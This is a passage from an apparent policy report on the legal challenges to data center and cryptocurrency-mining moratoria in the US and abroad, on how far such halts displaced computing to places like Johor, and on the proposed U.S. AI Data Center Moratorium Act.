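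New York lost part of its court case with Greenidge even though the judge agreed that the state had the power it claimed. In 2022, the Department of Environmental Conservation refused to renew the air permit for the company's gas plant on Seneca Lake, relying on the state's climate law rather than that year's mining law. The department confirmed the refusal in May 2024 after almost two years of internal appeals, and Greenidge sued that August.

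The climate law sets out three steps. An agency must first consider whether granting a permit would be inconsistent with the state's emissions limits. If it would, the agency must second give a detailed justification for exceeding the limits, and third identify alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. The department found that Greenidge's permit was inconsistent with the limits, but did not take the second or third step.

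In *Greenidge Generation LLC v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation* (2024), the Supreme Court in Yates County, a trial court, ruled separately on the agency's power and its reasoning.

Greenidge argued that a duty to "consider" emissions did not include the power to refuse permits. Justice Vincent Dinolfo disagreed, reasoning that without that power, considering emissions would be an academic exercise. Another trial court had reached the same conclusion in 2022 in a case about another gas plant, Danskammer.

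Dinolfo also accepted the department's finding on emissions. Greenidge pointed out that its plant emitted 70% less than it had in 1990, when it burned coal. The department replied that emissions had risen since 2016, when it issued the previous permit, and blamed mining for the increase. Dinolfo thought a rational official could have reached either conclusion, so he had to let the department's stand.

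The department said it had to look for a justification only if it was inclined to grant the permit. Dinolfo found nothing in the law that made that duty depend on the agency's inclination. He held that the department had to examine whether the plant was justified before refusing the permit on climate grounds alone.

Greenidge's plant always sent at least 7 MW to the public grid, and in March 2023 the grid operator refused to let it close temporarily for maintenance because there was too little spare power. The department's own administrative law judge said Greenidge should have a chance to present such evidence, since officials had never asked for it, but a senior official overruled her. Dinolfo annulled the department's refusal and told it to reconsider.

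The judge rejected Greenidge's accusation that the department simply disapproved of mining, because it was unclear how officials had reached their decision. Both sides called the ruling a victory, according to *Greenidge Decision Further Explores CLCPA's Regulatory Impact on Generating Facilities*, a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ.

The dispute ended in a settlement in November 2025, about a week before the department was due to hear evidence. French and Zhang (2025) reported in *Hochul administration approves permit deal for gas-powered cryptocurrency miner* that the plant could run for at least five more years. Greenidge announced that it would have to cut its permitted emissions by 44% by 2030, and its actual emissions by 25%. Its 2016 permit allowed about 583,000 tons a year, so the new limit would be about 326,000.

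The state gained little by refusing the permit before settling. In March 2022, Greenidge had offered to cut its permitted emissions by 40% by the end of 2025 and to emit no carbon by 2035. The settlement requires a slightly larger cut but gives the company about five more years to make it. Earthjustice's *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* criticized the settlement and pointed out that the department had reaffirmed its refusal three times.

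Greenidge had also appealed the part of the ruling that recognized the state's power to refuse permits. It withdrew that appeal under the settlement, and the appeals court closed the case in February 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*. The trial court's ruling that the state has this power therefore stands, but no appeals court has reviewed it.

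The plant mined cryptocurrency throughout. Its owner has since renamed itself Vulcan and wants another 200 MW from the grid to turn the site into a data center, according to *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026). The request is four times the threshold in the governor's 2026 order. The department would not say whether the order covers the project and said it had not received a new application.

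### When a moratorium takes property

The U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property. A restriction on land use can count as a taking if it is so severe that the owner has effectively lost the land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economic use of land is nearly always a taking. For less severe rules, courts apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which considers how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Owners usually lose under this test.

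The main case on moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that the agency had to pay them under *Lucas* because they had lost all use of their land during that time.

The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It reasoned that ownership extends into the future, so land keeps some value if the owner can build on it later. It also worried that automatic compensation would push governments to rush their planning or skip it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, comparing the moratorium to a forced lease, which the government would normally have to pay for.

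A moratorium can still be unlawful after *Tahoe-Sierra*. An owner can challenge it under *Penn Central*, and the majority suggested courts should view a moratorium of more than a year with "special skepticism". On that basis, Cleveland's three-month pause is much safer legally than East Fishkill's three-year one, which would last longer than the Tahoe moratorium.

Data center developers are generally in a weaker position than the Tahoe landowners. A data center moratorium usually leaves the owner free to build a warehouse or a factory, so the land still has an economic use. Delay also lowers a project's value but rarely eliminates it. If a project is worth $100 million today and investors want a 10% annual return, a one-year delay reduces its value to about $91 million, and a 32-month delay to about $78 million. The loss could be larger if a customer goes elsewhere in the meantime.

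A developer who wins a takings case usually gets compensation rather than permission to build, so a city that can afford this could keep its moratorium.

### Trenton and vested rights

Prologis wants permission to finish its 250 MW data center in Trenton, Ohio. It relies mainly on vested rights, a doctrine that protects owners from rule changes once their project has gone far enough. Many states require a valid permit and substantial spending in reliance on it, while some protect a developer once it files a complete application.

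| Developer's position when the rules change | Usual strength of a vested-rights claim |
|---|---|
| Owns land where data centers were allowed | Weak |
| Has filed a complete application | Strong in some states, weak in others |
| Has a valid permit but has spent little | Uncertain in many states |
| Has a valid permit and has spent heavily on construction | Strong |

Prologis appears to be in the strongest of these positions. Giella reports that Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in the district and began approving the company's plans that September. The city kept issuing permits after a resident appealed the site plan in April 2026, and the appeal failed in June. Prologis says it spent more than $42 million before voters approved the 25 MW limit in November.

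The residents' lawyers want the city to revoke the project's zoning certificate, and the city says it will defend the lawsuit. The city could argue that Prologis took a risk by building while the appeal was pending, but this seems weak because the appeal failed and the city kept issuing permits. If Prologis wins on vested rights, the limit could still apply to future data centers. The company also calls the amendment unconstitutional, and a ruling on that claim could have a wider effect.

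Putting the limit in the city charter does not help against a vested-rights claim, because a right that survives a new ordinance will usually survive a local vote too. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided this dispute by applying its old zoning rules to the contested project there.

### Due process claims against data center moratoria

Only a few developers had sued over local bans and moratoria by August 2026, according to *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* (Tom's Hardware). Many of these suits rely on due process. *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* (Law360) reports that developers across the country accuse cities and counties of passing moratoria aimed expressly at them.

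This accusation matters because the court in *Blocktree* distinguished general rules from decisions about particular companies. A pause on all data centers in a county looks like legislation, so the county probably does not owe each developer a hearing. If a council passes a pause the week after one company applies, and the pause affects only that company, it looks more like a decision about that company.

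The developer must still show that the stop took away a right it already had. Its best argument is that the zoning code allowed data centers by right, so officials had to approve any plan that met the code. If officials could have refused the project anyway, the developer had no right to approval.

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about which kind of property interest it was asserting, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The miners in *Blocktree* had the same problem. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the developer can refile with a clearer claim, and the decision does not establish that the moratorium was lawful.

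A cryptocurrency mining company has also sued Hawkins, Tennessee, over a ban, claiming violations of due process and equal protection. Equal protection requires governments to treat similar people alike, but American courts usually uphold different treatment of businesses if they can find any rational reason for it, and noise or electricity demand would probably be enough.

### Counties that may lack the power

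Developers have had more success by arguing that a local government had no power to impose a moratorium. Hill County was the first county in Texas to ban new data centers for a year. A developer sued, arguing that the county lacked this power, and the county withdrew the ban a week later. The case ended without a ruling.

Texas cities can zone land, but counties have only the powers the state legislature gives them, which generally do not include zoning. This is a serious problem because many large data centers go on rural land outside city limits. Arauz Peña (2026) reported in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* that legal challenges are making it difficult for communities in North Texas to stop or slow data centers. A small county may give in even if it has a reasonable case, because it has much less money for lawyers than the developer.

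Logan County, Illinois, backed away from a data center moratorium without a lawsuit. Its board approved the 12-month moratorium in May 2026, while Hut 8, a Bitcoin miner that has moved into data centers, was planning a $5 billion project there. The state's attorney, an elected lawyer who prosecutes crimes and advises the county, then declared the moratorium invalid. By July the county was preparing to consider the project, with a vote possible as early as August, according to Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*. No court had ruled on the moratorium, and one could have disagreed with the state's attorney.

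These examples suggest that a count of court rulings understates the law's effect on moratoria. A lawyer's warning can end a moratorium before a judge reviews it, and may also discourage neighboring counties from adopting their own.

### Why the earlier stops left so few rulings

Courts seem to have issued few reported rulings on whether the stops in Plattsburgh, Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin were lawful, possibly because the stops ended before a court could decide. Conifex waited more than 13 months after the cabinet's order for a trial ruling and more than 26 months for the appeal ruling, by which time the original pause had expired.

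Courts often dismiss such a case as moot, meaning that a decision would no longer make a practical difference. B.C. Hydro asked the Court of Appeal for British Columbia to dismiss the case on this ground, and the judges refused because a ruling might still help Conifex recover its place in the connection queue. But they also cited an Alberta case in which a court dismissed a challenge to a COVID-19 order after the government had replaced it with similar restrictions.

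Timing could explain the outcome in Plattsburgh, where the moratorium lasted eleven months, and perhaps in Amsterdam, where the first freeze lasted a year. It does not explain the outcome in Singapore, where the pause lasted more than two years, or in Dublin, where it has lasted nearly five.

Grandfathering is a better explanation. All four governments let existing facilities continue, and they generally spared projects with approvals or connection contracts, so the companies with the strongest claims to vested rights had little reason to sue. In Plattsburgh, as this explanation predicts, Coinmint did not sue over the moratorium, which exempted its running machines, but it did fight the Rider A deposit, which applied to them. Disputes also went to court in British Columbia, which stopped projects that were already in the queue, and in Trenton, where voters tried to stop a project under construction.

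Dependence on the regulator probably discouraged companies from suing in Singapore, but it explains less elsewhere. Coinmint fought the utility that sold it power, and Conifex needed a connection from B.C. Hydro. A company with one large project at stake may have little reason to protect its relationship with a regulator that has already refused it.

Officials also imposed the stops in ways that made them hard to challenge. Dutch law allowed no appeal against the decision to freeze permits, and Singapore published no order that a court could strike down. In Dublin, a developer would have had to dispute EirGrid's technical judgment that the local grid was full. Winning might not have helped much, because a court order to reconsider the application would not have supplied the missing power lines. Ireland's fuller policy of December 2025 gives lawyers something more definite to challenge, and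 a case brought by companies is now before the courts.

### What helped a stop survive

| Stop or restriction | Outcome by early December 2026 | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's pause | Upheld at trial and on appeal | Cabinet's power over the utilities commission |
| Grant County's rates | Federal claims dismissed; state claims undecided | No right to a particular rate |
| Greenidge's permit refusal | Annulled, then settled | Failure to consider a justification |
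| Hill County's ban | Withdrawn after a lawsuit | County authority |
| Logan County's moratorium | Declared invalid by the state's attorney | Validity; no court ruling |
| Trenton's 25 MW limit | Lawsuit pending | Vested rights |

Clear legal authority mattered most. British Columbia's pause survived in court because a statute let the cabinet direct the regulator, even where the cabinet's argument about miners' electricity use was open to doubt. Hill County had no comparable power. New York's 2026 order is in between, because the state can clearly refuse environmental permits, but it is less certain that a governor can tell officials to stop processing them.

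Good reasons helped governments defend a stop, but courts did not require proof that it was the best policy. British Columbia and Grant County both had figures showing that new mines could overwhelm their electricity planning. Greenidge's case shows that even a well-supported finding may not be enough if the law also requires officials to answer another question. New York could have avoided its defeat in that case by holding the hearing its own administrative law judge had recommended.

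Sparing projects under construction also makes a stop much easier to defend, but it allows more computing capacity to be built. Under New York's 2026 order, a developer that had spent millions on land and designs but narrowly missed the cutoff for state applications would be a sympathetic plaintiff. Without a permit, however, it would probably have a weaker vested-rights claim than Prologis. Its best chance might be to wait until the freeze has lasted more than a year, then challenge both the governor's authority and the lack of an end date.

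## What the stops did to the amount and location of computing

Computing kept growing under most of the stops because they exempted projects that already had approval. Data centers in Ireland used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, the year EirGrid stopped accepting new ones in Dublin. The increase might have been larger without the halt, so it does not prove that the halt failed. Measuring the effect of any stop requires guessing how much companies would have built without it.

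### Irish data centers since 2021

The best figures for any of the five main cases come from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), which publishes a separate series for data centers' metered electricity use.

| Year | Data centers' use (GWh) | Increase on the previous year (GWh) | Share of all metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 18% |
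| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 23% |

Between 2021 and 2025, data centers' average power draw rose from about 460 MW to about 875 MW, while all other customers together used only about 3% more. Nearly all of the increase must have gone to sites that had contracts before the halt, because only one project with a later connection offer had come online.

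The CSO identifies data centers by searching for known operators, reading industry reports and checking what large electricity users do, so it may miscount a few. Its total for 2025 is well below the energy regulator's projection of 9.4 terawatt-hours, which may cover more sites. Neither problem is large enough to account for the growth.

Estimating what would have happened without the halt is much harder. Data centers' electricity use grew by about 23% a year from 2017 to 2021. At that rate it would have reached about 9,100 GWh in 2025, roughly 1,500 GWh above the actual figure. But the same growth averaged about 560 GWh a year, and at that pace use would have reached only 6,300 GWh, roughly 1,400 GWh below the actual figure. The first extrapolation suggests that the halt had a substantial effect and the second that it had none, and there is no strong reason to prefer either.

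The timing is slightly more informative. A data center that EirGrid turned away in late 2021 would probably have opened in 2024 or later, and the annual increase fell by about 40% in 2024. A halt on new connections would be expected to cause such a drop, though customers may also have filled the existing buildings more slowly. The halt has probably started to reduce the amount of computing in Ireland, but the data are not sufficient to estimate by how much.

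### Singapore's delayed plateau

Singapore's data center capacity grew by about 40% after the government paused new approvals, from about 1,000 MW in 2021, according to MTI, to 1,400 MW by May 2024, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third*. None of the 80 MW from the first competition had opened by then, so most of the increase probably came from the 768 MW that MTI had approved in the five years before its 2021 reply. Some of it may reflect different definitions, since only the 2021 figure is explicitly for IT capacity.

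After that, growth seems to have almost stopped. In February 2026 Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), again put the total at just over 1.4 gigawatts. Because these figures are rounded, capacity could still have grown by 50 MW or so, but a plateau makes sense once companies had finished the sites approved before the pause. If that explains the plateau, the pause affected capacity most clearly about five years after it began and two years after it officially ended.

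By a rough estimate, seven more years of approvals at the rate before the pause would have added about 1,075 MW, roughly 800 MW more than Singapore awarded. The AI boom would have brought more applications, but Singapore might have refused many of them anyway because of its electricity and emissions limits. High costs would also have driven some companies away. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026) cites a construction cost of $14.53 per watt, the second highest in the world after Tokyo. At that price, a 50 MW data center costs more than $700 million.

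### What left Amsterdam

The evidence for Amsterdam is weaker because most of it comes from the industry and covers the whole region, including many municipalities that never froze permits. The Dutch Data Center Association (2021) reported that operators in the Amsterdam market added 51 MW in 2020, even though the freeze lasted until that summer. The property firm CBRE expected a record 71 MW to be added in 2021. A data center takes years to plan and build, so most projects that opened in 2020 must have had their permits before July 2019.

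In 2023 the Amsterdam region added 62 MW, the least of Europe's five largest data center markets, according to the news site DatacenterDynamics. London, the next lowest, added 82 MW. Amsterdam's market, which had been growing by 10–15% a year before the freeze, still grew afterward but lost ground to its rivals. CBRE's Andrew Jay blamed the freeze and expected Paris to overtake Amsterdam. By 2023, however, the national ban on hyperscale data centers and the shortage of grid capacity were also discouraging developers, and one year's figures are not enough to separate these causes.

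The Dutch Data Center Association also counted 189 data centers in the Netherlands in 2019 and 187 in 2023, while the number of colocation companies fell from 111 to 95. These counts are a poor guide to the amount of computing, since companies can merge and one new building can hold more computers than several old ones.

Some projects probably moved elsewhere in the Netherlands. In 2021 the research firm PB7 found plans for 211,000 square meters of new data center space, more than a third of it outside the Amsterdam region. The Dutch Data Center Association called the growing demand outside the region an important effect of the freeze. But the industry and the national government were already trying to spread data centers out, and not all planned data centers get built. In 2024 Google began building a €600 million data center in Groningen, in the north. Google might well have built there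 without the freeze, because it and other large companies already had sites far from Amsterdam.

The association later said that the freeze had sharply reduced international demand and pushed it elsewhere in Europe, especially demand for the large blocks of space that cloud companies rent. Jay agreed that the largest companies were looking elsewhere, and said they accounted for 85–90% of new capacity in any quarter. Both know these customers well, but the association also has an interest in looser rules. DCD does not name a project that left Amsterdam for a particular foreign city, so the amount of computing that moved abroad remains unknown.

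A stop can also discourage projects it does not legally cover. Edgar van Essen, who runs a data center company in Amsterdam, said the two municipalities made up less than 20% of the area, but American companies saw headlines about Amsterdam closing and went to another city. If he is right, the freeze drove some projects away from neighboring towns as well as sending others to them.

### Johor's growth after the pause

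Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is the most common example of displacement, the movement of computing from a place that restricts it to one that does not. Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020 and about 80% of Malaysia's total by 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, an international organization that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies.

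Estimates of Johor's data center capacity vary widely because they count different things. AMRO's figures for 2024 come from the property firm Knight Frank and include only working data centers. JLL also estimates capacity, and DC Byte (2024) adds projects under construction and in planning. Invest Johor, the state's investment agency, gives a much higher number in *JS-SEZ embeds RM91.1bil growth deep into Johor's local economy*. The best check on these estimates is the electricity that data centers actually draw, which Malaysia's energy minister reported to parliament (Choy, 2026, *Malaysia’s data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity*).

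| Source | Type of figure | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | Industry | Johor's capacity | 10 MW in 2021; 500 MW projected for 2025 |
| AMRO | Industry data in an official report | Johor's working data centers | 397 MW in 2024 |
| DC Byte | Industry | Johor, including planned sites | More than 1,500 MW in February 2024 |
| Invest Johor | State government | Johor's "capacity" | 1 MW in 2022; nearly 2,000 MW in 2025 |
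| Choy | National government | Power drawn by all Malaysian data centers | 1,102 MW in April 2026 |

Invest Johor's figure of nearly 2,000 MW may be the maximum the sites are allowed to draw. It cannot be the power they use, because all of Malaysia's data centers together drew little more than half that in 2026.

Data centers' power use in peninsular Malaysia still grew more than fivefold between June 2024 and early 2026. Tenaga Nasional, the main utility there, supplied them with 190 MW in June 2024 and 248 MW that September, according to The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024). It had already built connections for 1,700 MW, and its managers expected customers to use 60–70% of that by the end of 2024. The load did not reach that range until early 2026, more than a year later than they expected. It was then 1,050 MW, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges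 on data centre expansion* (2026).

#### How much of it the pause caused

AMRO says Singapore's pause helped Johor's data center boom but lists several other causes. Malaysia had the lowest average electricity price among Southeast Asia's five largest economies, spare generating capacity, plenty of water and little risk of earthquakes. Johor is also close enough to Singapore to use its undersea cables and call on its technicians. Tension between the United States and China made Malaysia attractive to companies from both countries. Many of these advantages existed before 2019, when Johor had hardly any data centers, so the pause probably helps explain why the boom began when it did. DC Byte attributes much of the early growth to the pause.

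The pause explains much less of the later growth. DayOne, which is building a 20 MW data center in Singapore, also has an AI campus in Johor with 473 MW of IT capacity. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that the campus has computing power equivalent to 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Builders began clearing the land in June 2023, more than ten months after Singapore opened its first competition for new capacity. The campus is more than eight times the size of the average data center Singapore approved in the five years before its minister's 2021 reply, so Singapore would probably never have accepted it.

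If Singapore had otherwise kept approving data centers at its old pace, the pause would have moved at most roughly 800 MW of capacity, the estimated amount of missing approvals. Even if all of that went to Johor, it would be about 15% of the 5,500 MW that Invest Johor says the state has approved. Most of Johor's planned capacity therefore serves new demand, much of it from AI, that would have had to be met outside Singapore even without the pause. The pause may still have helped Johor win that demand by bringing in the first companies and making the state known as a data center location.

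#### The problem moves too

Malaysia now has some of the same problems that led Singapore to act. Data centers have used an average of 7% of its electricity in 2026, about the same share that Singapore's government estimated for its own data centers in 2020. The share reached a record 9.3% in one hot week in August, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Officials think the share in peninsular Malaysia could reach 31% by 2035. The country also plans to close its coal plants and needs another 9 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity by 2032.

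Moving a data center from gas-powered Singapore to Malaysia can reduce Singapore's emissions, but it probably increases global emissions as long as Malaysia burns coal. Malaysia has also become more selective. According to AMRO, officials rejected about 30% of the data center applications submitted in Johor between June and October 2024, mostly because developers had not shown that they would use resources sustainably.

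### Batam

Plans for data centers are poor evidence of displacement, as the Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore, shows. DC Byte's *Batam* says the market emerged at the peak of Singapore's pause and counts 623 MW across 17 facilities, but this includes sites at an early stage of planning. Most of the working facilities were older ones run by local telecommunications companies. JLL's *Batam* (2025) found only about 6 MW fully in use in August 2025, six years after the pause began, with 80 MW in development.

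Batam had land for sale but too little power. JLL expected the power shortage to limit growth until 2026 or 2027, but developers were buying land anyway. DayOne has since signed an agreement for about 450 MW of electricity that the local utility will supply in stages during 2026 and 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Batam powers ahead as Southeast Asia's emerging hyperscale data center hub* (2026). Batam may therefore follow Johor, but its data centers would serve the AI demand of the late 2020s more than the customers Singapore turned away in 2019.

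### China's ban on running mines

In 2021, China ordered its cryptocurrency miners to switch off machines that were already running, citing financial stability and energy conservation. China had been the largest mining country, so the effect was visible in Bitcoin's hashrate, the total number of guesses per second that miners' computers make at the network's puzzle.

The worldwide hashrate fell to 57 exahashes per second (57 billion billion guesses) on June 27, 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By December 21, just under six months later, it had almost returned to its level before the ban, at 194 exahashes. The low point was therefore about 70% below the pre-ban level. In February 2022 the hashrate reached a record 248 exahashes.

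Analysts infer the hashrate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, which depends partly on luck, so the lowest single day may exaggerate the fall. The ban almost certainly caused most of the fall, since nothing else at the time would explain so many machines stopping at once. Without the ban, the hashrate would probably have been higher than 194 exahashes by December, because miners were buying new machines throughout the year. The recovery therefore does not show that every Chinese machine was restarted elsewhere.

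#### Where the miners went

The United States gained most. Its miners produced 26 exahashes in June 2021, 43 in August and 71 in January 2022, which was 38% of the world total. But American mining was already growing quickly before June, from 16 exahashes in January 2021. If it had kept growing at the same monthly rate, it would have reached about 53 exahashes by January 2022 without any further effect from China's ban. On that assumption, the ban accounts for about 18 of the 45 exahashes that the country gained after June. New York had almost 10% of American mining at the end of 2021, less than a year before the state froze permits for gas-powered mines.

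Kazakhstan was the other main destination. It had 18% of the world's mining in August 2021, but that winter power failures and an internet shutdown forced its miners to suspend work, the government raised their taxes, and its share fell to 13%. Russia's hashrate fell from about 14 exahashes per second in August to 9 in January, although the country borders China and has cheap energy. The Cambridge researchers suggested that the Russian central bank's hostility to mining might have deterred newcomers.

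#### The miners who stayed

The Cambridge data showed no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30 exahashes in September, or 22% of the world total. In January 2022 China still had 21%. Miners could not have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so the researchers concluded that many had probably never stopped and had spent the summer disguising their location.

The disguise worked because the Cambridge researchers located miners by where they appeared to connect from. This data came from several pools, which most miners join to combine their computing and share the coins. A miner in Sichuan who used a virtual private network could appear to be in Germany. The data showed 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mining. They thought that Chinese miners had become more confident by September and switched to faster services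 inside China.

Because some miners in China hid their location, the figures for July and August were too low for China and too high for other countries, and some of the apparent move abroad never happened. The worldwide hashrate is unaffected because it does not depend on where miners say they are. The Cambridge researchers believed that the hidden miners relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

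Enforcement in China also failed to eliminate mining in later years. By October 2025 the country was again the third-largest for mining, with 14% of the world total, according to industry data in LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Miners were using cheap electricity and a surplus created by a data center boom in some provinces.

### Why mines moved faster than data centers

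A Bitcoin machine is about the size of a shoebox and works on its own, so its owner can ship it to any site with cheap power and an internet connection. The Bitcoin network issues coins at a roughly fixed rate and makes its puzzle easier when fewer machines compete. After a 70% fall in the hashrate, each remaining machine eventually earns more than three times as many coins. China's ban therefore made mining more profitable outside China, which helped pay for moving the machines.

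AI chips are also small enough to ship, but the data centers they need can take years to build. DayOne's campus in Johor took about 18 months from land clearing to its first 50 MW, and 40 months to reach 473 MW. Connecting to the grid can take even longer than construction. Tenaga Nasional used to need 36 months to connect a data center and now needs as little as 12 for some, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026).

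A moratorium on new data centers rarely makes companies move existing machines. It changes where they build next, which takes several years to have an effect. Statistics from the first two or three years usually show little change, as they did in Ireland and Singapore.

If a government instead switched off AI data centers that were already running, the owners would need empty halls elsewhere. Malaysia seems to have some room, since its data centers draw about 950 MW less than their approved maximum, but the operators there have probably promised much of that to customers still installing equipment. Large AI sites would also be harder to hide than Chinese mining operations were, since Epoch AI could follow the construction of DayOne's campus from satellite images.

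### One city, one country or many

A stop in one city has little effect on the total amount of computing as long as a nearby town can supply the power. Data center developers in Amsterdam could look elsewhere in the Netherlands, and companies that Plattsburgh turned away could look to Massena. The city may still get what it wanted, since a data center 100 kilometers away does not use the city's land or overload its transformers.

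A stop in one country has a larger effect if its neighbors are short of power. Singapore's companies could turn to neighboring Johor, but Batam could offer them very little for six years. The country's size also matters. Singapore's pause was too small to noticeably affect the world's supply of computing, whereas China's ban reduced Bitcoin mining worldwide for half a year.

A moratorium's effect on the total amount of computing also depends on whether chips or buildings with power are scarcer. If chip factories are already selling everything they can make, and some countries have empty data centers with power, a moratorium elsewhere changes where the chips run but not how many run. If power and buildings are scarce everywhere, each blocked data center leaves some chips unused or unsold, and the total falls.

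If many countries stopped approving data centers at the same time, developers would have fewer places to build. Thailand's freeze and Johor's rejections have already reduced the options in Southeast Asia. But even a stop in every country would leave a lot of approved capacity to build. The Malaysian utility Tenaga Nasional alone has 36 data center projects with a combined maximum demand of 4,500 MW, and Choy reports that Malaysian data centers use about 54% of their approved maximum. At that level of use, the utility's data center load would more than double from its early 2026 level without any new approvals.

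## Using a construction halt to stop AI development

Few of the governments described so far were trying to slow down AI. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to data center construction partly for that purpose.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill with the same operative text, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in June.

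The bill counts a facility as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first has no minimum size and covers any facility whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The second depends only on equipment and covers any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or that cools its hardware with liquid.

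An inspector can apply the equipment test without knowing what the computers do, but the test also covers facilities that have nothing to do with AI. A 25 MW Bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in coolant would meet it, and so would a large scientific supercomputer. Unlike New York's Executive Order 62, the bill has no exemption for research.

From the day the bill became law, no construction or upgrading of data centers could "commence or proceed". The bill would therefore stop work on half-finished buildings, which were generally exempt in all five main cases, and their owners would probably sue for compensation. Existing data centers could keep running. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but it treats server racks as part of a data center, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count.

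The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensured three things:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs and need the consent of affected communities.

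One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. This last requirement matters most in practice, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the other conditions. The first condition is a weaker safety measure than it looks. It concerns the release of products, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms.

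#### The export ban

The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to countries without comparable laws. The United States does not have such laws, and probably no country would qualify at first, since the conditions include labor standards and community consent as well as AI safety.

The sponsors intend the export ban to stop developers from moving their data centers abroad. A developer who could not build in Ohio could not simply send its American chips to Johor. However, factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so the ban's reach would depend on how far the Commerce Department applied American export law to goods made abroad. The ban would not cover chips that Chinese companies design and manufacture themselves.

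#### The safety purpose

The bill's findings show that its sponsors were concerned about the dangers of AI as well as electricity use. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause training for six months, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the goal as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

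The findings also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as open to a pause or slowdown. Both made their support conditional on other countries acting too, and Hassabis's also depended on other companies doing so. Their statements therefore support the case for an international agreement better than the case for a halt in one country.

The House sponsors put less emphasis on catastrophe. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaces "the future of humanity" from Sanders's summary with "long-term economic and social stability", although the bill itself contains the original phrase.

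### Who wants a national halt

The bill's supporters have different concerns. Ocasio-Cortez objected to government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills. At a November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the grid, and air and water pollution, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, hosted the event.

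Some Republicans share the concern about electricity bills. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a moratorium in November, after his party's midterm losses, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). In February he had cosponsored legislation that would require data centers to have their own power source.

Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, called the proposed national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response", though he agreed that AI companies should not pass infrastructure costs on to households. He also doubted that everyone demanding accountability from the companies would vote to stop construction. Fine Day Radio's *Progressive lawmakers propose halt to new AI data centers nationwide* reported that critics in both parties have warned that a halt could give China an advantage.

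Hasan's objection is strong if the aim is to protect household budgets, because a tariff like New York's Rider A can make large users pay their full costs without keeping them out. It is much weaker if the aim is to slow AI, since a company that pays those costs can still train its model. The strength of the objection about China depends on how well the export ban would work and how much China could build with its own chips.

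Neither version has passed a committee. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

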